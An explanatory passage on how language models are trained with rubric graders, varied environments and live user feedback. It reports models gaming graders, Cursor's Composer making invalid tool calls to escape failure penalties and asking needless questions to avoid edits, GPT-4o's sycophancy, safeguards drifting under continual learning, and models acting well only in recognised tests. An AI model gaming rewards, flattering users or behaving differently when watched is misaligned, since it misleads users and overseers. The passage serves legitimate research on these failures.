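One language model used to grade competition mathematics passed 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Its *J*, the share of right answers passed minus the share of wrong answers passed, was therefore about 0.5. If those errors were random, a model trained on its grades would learn roughly half as fast as one trained on perfect grades. Random false passes raise the expected score of every wrong answer equally, and subtracting the group's average score removes this shared increase. In one experiment, reversing the scores for 40 per cent of the questions only lowered a Qwen model's final result from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed.

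Grading errors that a model can trigger are much more damaging. When researchers made a grader pass any answer containing the word "python", a model solved 0.6 per cent of arithmetic problems instead of 85.6 per cent. Another grader was easily fooled by phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With a third grader, half of the training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

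Those failures are easy to spot, but a model can exploit a rubric while still writing sensible-looking answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the grader. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the model had just started to get credit for and had three leading models check whether the credit was deserved. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

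The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the grader passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that recommended a drug without the required warning. Sometimes it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger grader, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

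A better grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

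About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing everything an answer should avoid is much harder. A model trained this way might write a restructuring plan that mentions every legal duty and cost but gets several figures wrong. The judges in this study were also language models, and each setting had only one training run, but the reversal appeared with both graders and in both subjects.

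*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias might favour length, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. If adding such features is easier than improving the answer, training will increase them.

Developers have some partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Hiding 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best and raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 per cent on one benchmark and 7 per cent on another. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a penalty for excessive length and a second model that reduces the grader's training reward when the grader reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning. These methods make the grader harder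 to exploit, but they can't add a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### More varied tasks

Another approach is to train on many more kinds of task, so that fewer of the tasks in real use are unfamiliar to the model. *RLVE* did this with 400 hand-built environments. Each has a program that generates new problems and another that checks the answers. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers without running any code.

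Training starts with the easiest problems in each environment. Once the model solves at least 90 per cent of the problems at its current hardest level, the program adds a harder one, with a longer list for example, and eventually drops the easiest levels. This keeps most problems at a difficulty where the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

The researchers applied the method to a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on its old training data. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, code and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing to train on the old data raised the average by 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the computing power. The comparison changed both the variety of tasks and the way their difficulty was set, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. In separate experiments, each change improved results on environments held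 back for testing.

Building 400 environments by hand takes a lot of expert work. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them instead, asking for eight environments on each of about 100 topics. A model then reviewed the code and questions, and the researchers discarded environments in which harder settings didn't lower the success rate. This left 418 of the roughly 800 environments.

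Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2 per cent. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent, although the researchers had added no mathematics data. Spreading the same total number of problems over more environments also improved results.

The gain on Big-Bench Hard may be smaller than it looks. The researchers produced many of the training topics by showing a model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks, so the benchmark influenced the choice of topics. When the untrained model received three worked examples with each question, it scored 70.4 per cent, while the trained model scored 73.2. The trained model's lead shrank from about 9 points to 3, which suggests that much of the training taught the model an approach it could also pick up from examples.

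He and his colleagues also removed topics that a program couldn't check. The museum volunteer might benefit if a model got better at keeping track of constraints. But neither project adds tasks in which the main difficulty is finding out what someone needs, so making thousands of puzzles increases variety without necessarily bringing training closer to use.

Some alignment researchers want to broaden safety training as well. They propose generating many situations in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision, such as whether to evade human control, and varying the setting, length and minor details. Adding a small proportion of much more varied examples might have few drawbacks.

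The main objection to training on invented crises is that they look artificial, so a model might learn to behave well only when it recognises one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect results on familiar dilemmas give some reason to worry about this. Supporters reply that more varied contexts would make the training scenes harder to recognise. It may be more practical to vary ordinary training, as Anthropic did when it added irrelevant tools and more varied instructions to existing chats.

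### Learning from users' choices

Developers who train a model on real use don't have to imagine how people will use it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains some of its models on how programmers respond to them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes this training for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

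To explain the method, the company uses a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent and otherwise staying silent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits elsewhere in the code.

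The algorithm needs data from the current version of the model, because people's reactions to old suggestions are a poor guide to how they would respond to new ones. Cursor therefore released a new version, collected reactions and prepared the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so even a short period provided plenty of data. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and programmers benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

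Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer, while real sessions include both. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release it about five hours after the cycle began. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

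Composer also found ways to exploit the rewards. The training system at first discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

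Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people who want working code will complain when they don't get it. The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. A faulty edit can stay in the code for months because nobody has found the mistake. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, which is too soon for a finance director to judge a restructuring plan.

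### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when users like a model's fault. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

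The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't separate the changes' effects, so the ratings were probably a cause of the sycophancy but not necessarily the only one.

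The tests before release failed for a related reason. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. Users' approval in a trial can't show whether the reward was a good one when their approval is part of that reward.

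OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when quantitative results are good. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus. The update therefore failed partly because OpenAI had not kept up with changing use.

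When users accept code or rate a reply highly, they show what they want at the time. Programmers usually get more evidence soon afterward, because a wrong suggestion may crash the program. Someone who is told that confronting a relative is brave may give the reply a thumbs-up and learn that it was bad advice only after the argument. User feedback is least reliable for the kinds of advice that are also hard to grade in other ways.

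### Testing a model that keeps changing

Frequent updates help training keep up with use, whereas in the experiment with year labels, each round of retraining fixed only the previous year's failures. But a safety test covers only the version tested. At one release every five hours, Composer could go through 14 versions in the three days that Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how learning from users could weaken an AI system's safeguards even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to help with an attack on a computer system, and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most people who say this may be telling the truth. But if the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually become more willing to help anyone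 who objects to a refusal.

Tests that compare each version only with the one before can miss small changes. For example, a model might refuse 99 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests, and each update might lower the true rate by 0.02 percentage points. Chance alone makes the measured difference between two versions vary by about 0.4 points, so no single drop would be noticeable. After 144 updates, or 30 days of updates every five hours, the rate would have fallen by nearly 3 points. The developer could detect this decline by comparing every version with the one that passed the full tests.

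The initiative proposes limiting how far a model can drift before it needs a new evaluation. It also suggests keeping logs of what the model learned, and separating the parts of a model that support safe behaviour from those that learn from users. Nobody has fully developed these measures, and developers don't yet know how to make the separation reliably. Continuous testing also risks letting the tests into the data the model learns from.

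The initiative's scenarios are hypothetical, and it doesn't think the leading models use continual learning at scale yet. Cursor's system is also less extreme than an assistant that changes after every conversation, since the company tests each version before releasing it. Those tests can catch known problems quickly, and a fault may last only hours. They are much less likely to catch a fault like sycophancy before someone has thought to measure it.

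### Private and specialised work

Cursor is looking at ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which might help with cases like the bank's in-house framework. Customers could also fine-tune a model themselves on their own past work. If they train an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer learns nothing from the data. If they use a closed developer's service, they normally have to upload the examples and rely on the contract to stop the developer from using them to train models for other customers.

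Fine-tuning suits work that an organisation does often. The bank may have thousands of code changes that its staff have reviewed. A company that restructures once in ten years has almost nothing to train on, and the museum has only one catalogue to move. Training on a narrow set of examples can also damage a model's other abilities or its conduct, and few customers can test for that as thoroughly as a developer can. Only the customer benefits from the improvement, and it may have to repeat the fine-tuning when a new model comes out.

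Federated learning would let many organisations improve one shared model without handing over their files. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. The developer then combines the changes:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here Δ*ₖ* is the change from organisation *k*, *nₖ* is the number of examples it used and *n* is the total. If one hospital supplies 900 letters and another supplies 100, the first has nine times as much influence, so the shared model may learn little about how the second hospital works.

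The developer doesn't receive the letters, but changes in weights can reveal parts of the text that produced them. Encryption can hide each hospital's contribution and show the developer only the total. Each hospital needs computers powerful enough to train the model and access to its weights, which developers of closed models guard carefully. Federated learning moves the training to where the data are, but someone at each hospital would still have to provide good examples or a way to score the model's attempts.

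Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. A developer or a customer could use it to train a model on real letters and then have that model write artificial ones. Let *M* be the process that produces the artificial letters, and let *D* and *D′* be two collections that differ by one real letter. The process satisfies the strictest form of differential privacy if, for every possible set of outputs *S*,

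$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With ε = 1, adding one employee's letter can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. The training program achieves this kind of guarantee, or usually a slightly weaker one, by limiting how much each letter can change the weights and adding random noise. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the artificial letters less accurate.

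This protection conflicts with learning about rare work. If ten letters share a feature, the limit on their combined effect is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the artificial letters can reproduce common patterns clearly. A feature found in only one letter must have almost no effect on them. The artificial letters might teach a model how personnel officers usually write about a return to work, but not how one of them dealt with an unusual illness. The guarantee also doesn't protect a secret that appears in hundreds of a company's letters, such as a planned closure. Protecting all the company's records as a unit would fix that but also hide any habits peculiar to the company.

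If the customer runs the process, the developer receives only the artificial letters, but a developer that runs it itself must first have the originals.

The most direct option is to buy real past work. A consulting firm could sell the files, instructions and finished plan from an old restructuring, which would give a developer a realistic task. The developer would see everything the firm didn't remove, so the firm would probably need its client's permission, and clients may be willing to release only old or uncontroversial projects. Removing names and figures protects people but can also remove what made the task difficult. For example, if working out the redundancy cost depends on matching a contract to an email, blacking out the amounts leaves nothing to calculate.

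Past work has an advantage over the privacy methods because the seller may know what happened afterwards. A developer could buy a plan from 2019 along with the company's accounts for the next three years, and wouldn't have to wait for the results. However, the accounts show only how the chosen plan turned out. If the model proposed closing a different factory, nobody could tell from the accounts whether that would have worked better.

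### Asking for help and holding back

None of these remedies covers everything, so a model also needs a sensible way to handle unfamiliar tasks. Plaut argues that developers should accept that distribution shift will happen and train AI systems to notice it, then ask for help or take a safe course such as doing nothing. Constant human supervision would be too slow and expensive, but one person might be able to supervise many systems that ask for help only when they need it.

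A simple rule shows when asking makes sense. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, it should ask when

$$(1-p)L>c$$

When ChatGPT wrote the Excel macro that deleted whole rows, a question would have taken perhaps a minute of the user's time. If the deletion lost the user a day's work, or 480 minutes, asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above about 0.2 per cent. A wrong choice between two greetings in a letter takes only a few seconds to correct, so the model should just pick one.

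The hard part is estimating *p* in an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and his collaborators studied this problem by comparing several rules for when to ask for help, using the CoinRun program that had learned to run to the right-hand wall. At each step, the program could continue or ask a mentor that knew the real goal to take over for the rest of the level.

Under one of the two best rules, the program asked for help when it gave no single move a high enough probability. Under the other, it asked at random, with the same small chance at every step. If that chance is 1 per cent, the program will have asked in 39 per cent of levels by step 50 and in 87 per cent by step 200. It is therefore more likely to ask in longer levels, which tend to be the ones where it has run past the coin. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start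 of each level, whether to ask.

Plaut calls the results moderate at best. Asking after a delay works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, but it wouldn't help an agent that deletes the wrong files in its first minute. He suspects the detection methods failed because moving one small coin is a much subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. Many changes in real work are just as subtle, such as one unusual clause in an otherwise standard contract.

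Plaut accepts the objection that a badly aligned system would hide its uncertainty, but he proposes asking for help as part of training a system to be aligned, not as a way to catch one already working against its users. If a system is unsure what its goal should be, it has a reason to ask. Another objection is that people may not have time to answer. Plaut thinks developers shouldn't use AI for high-stakes work they can't at least partly supervise, but he expects commercial pressure to make some do so, which is why he also studies caution without outside help.

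Cursor's Tab model learned from an enormous number of reactions in real use to hold back when programmers were unlikely to want a suggestion, and its users benefited. A bad suggestion also did little harm. Cursor's Composer model learned to ask questions, but partly because this avoided penalties for its edits. A reward for caution needs to come with a penalty for unnecessary questions, or the model can keep its score up by never attempting the difficult part of a task.

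One good question could settle whether to merge two records for the same vase in the museum's catalogue, but the model would first have to detect that archivists disagree about this. If training on ordinary databases has taught it to merge duplicates, it may merge the records without asking, much as the CoinRun program ran to the wall even when the coin was elsewhere.
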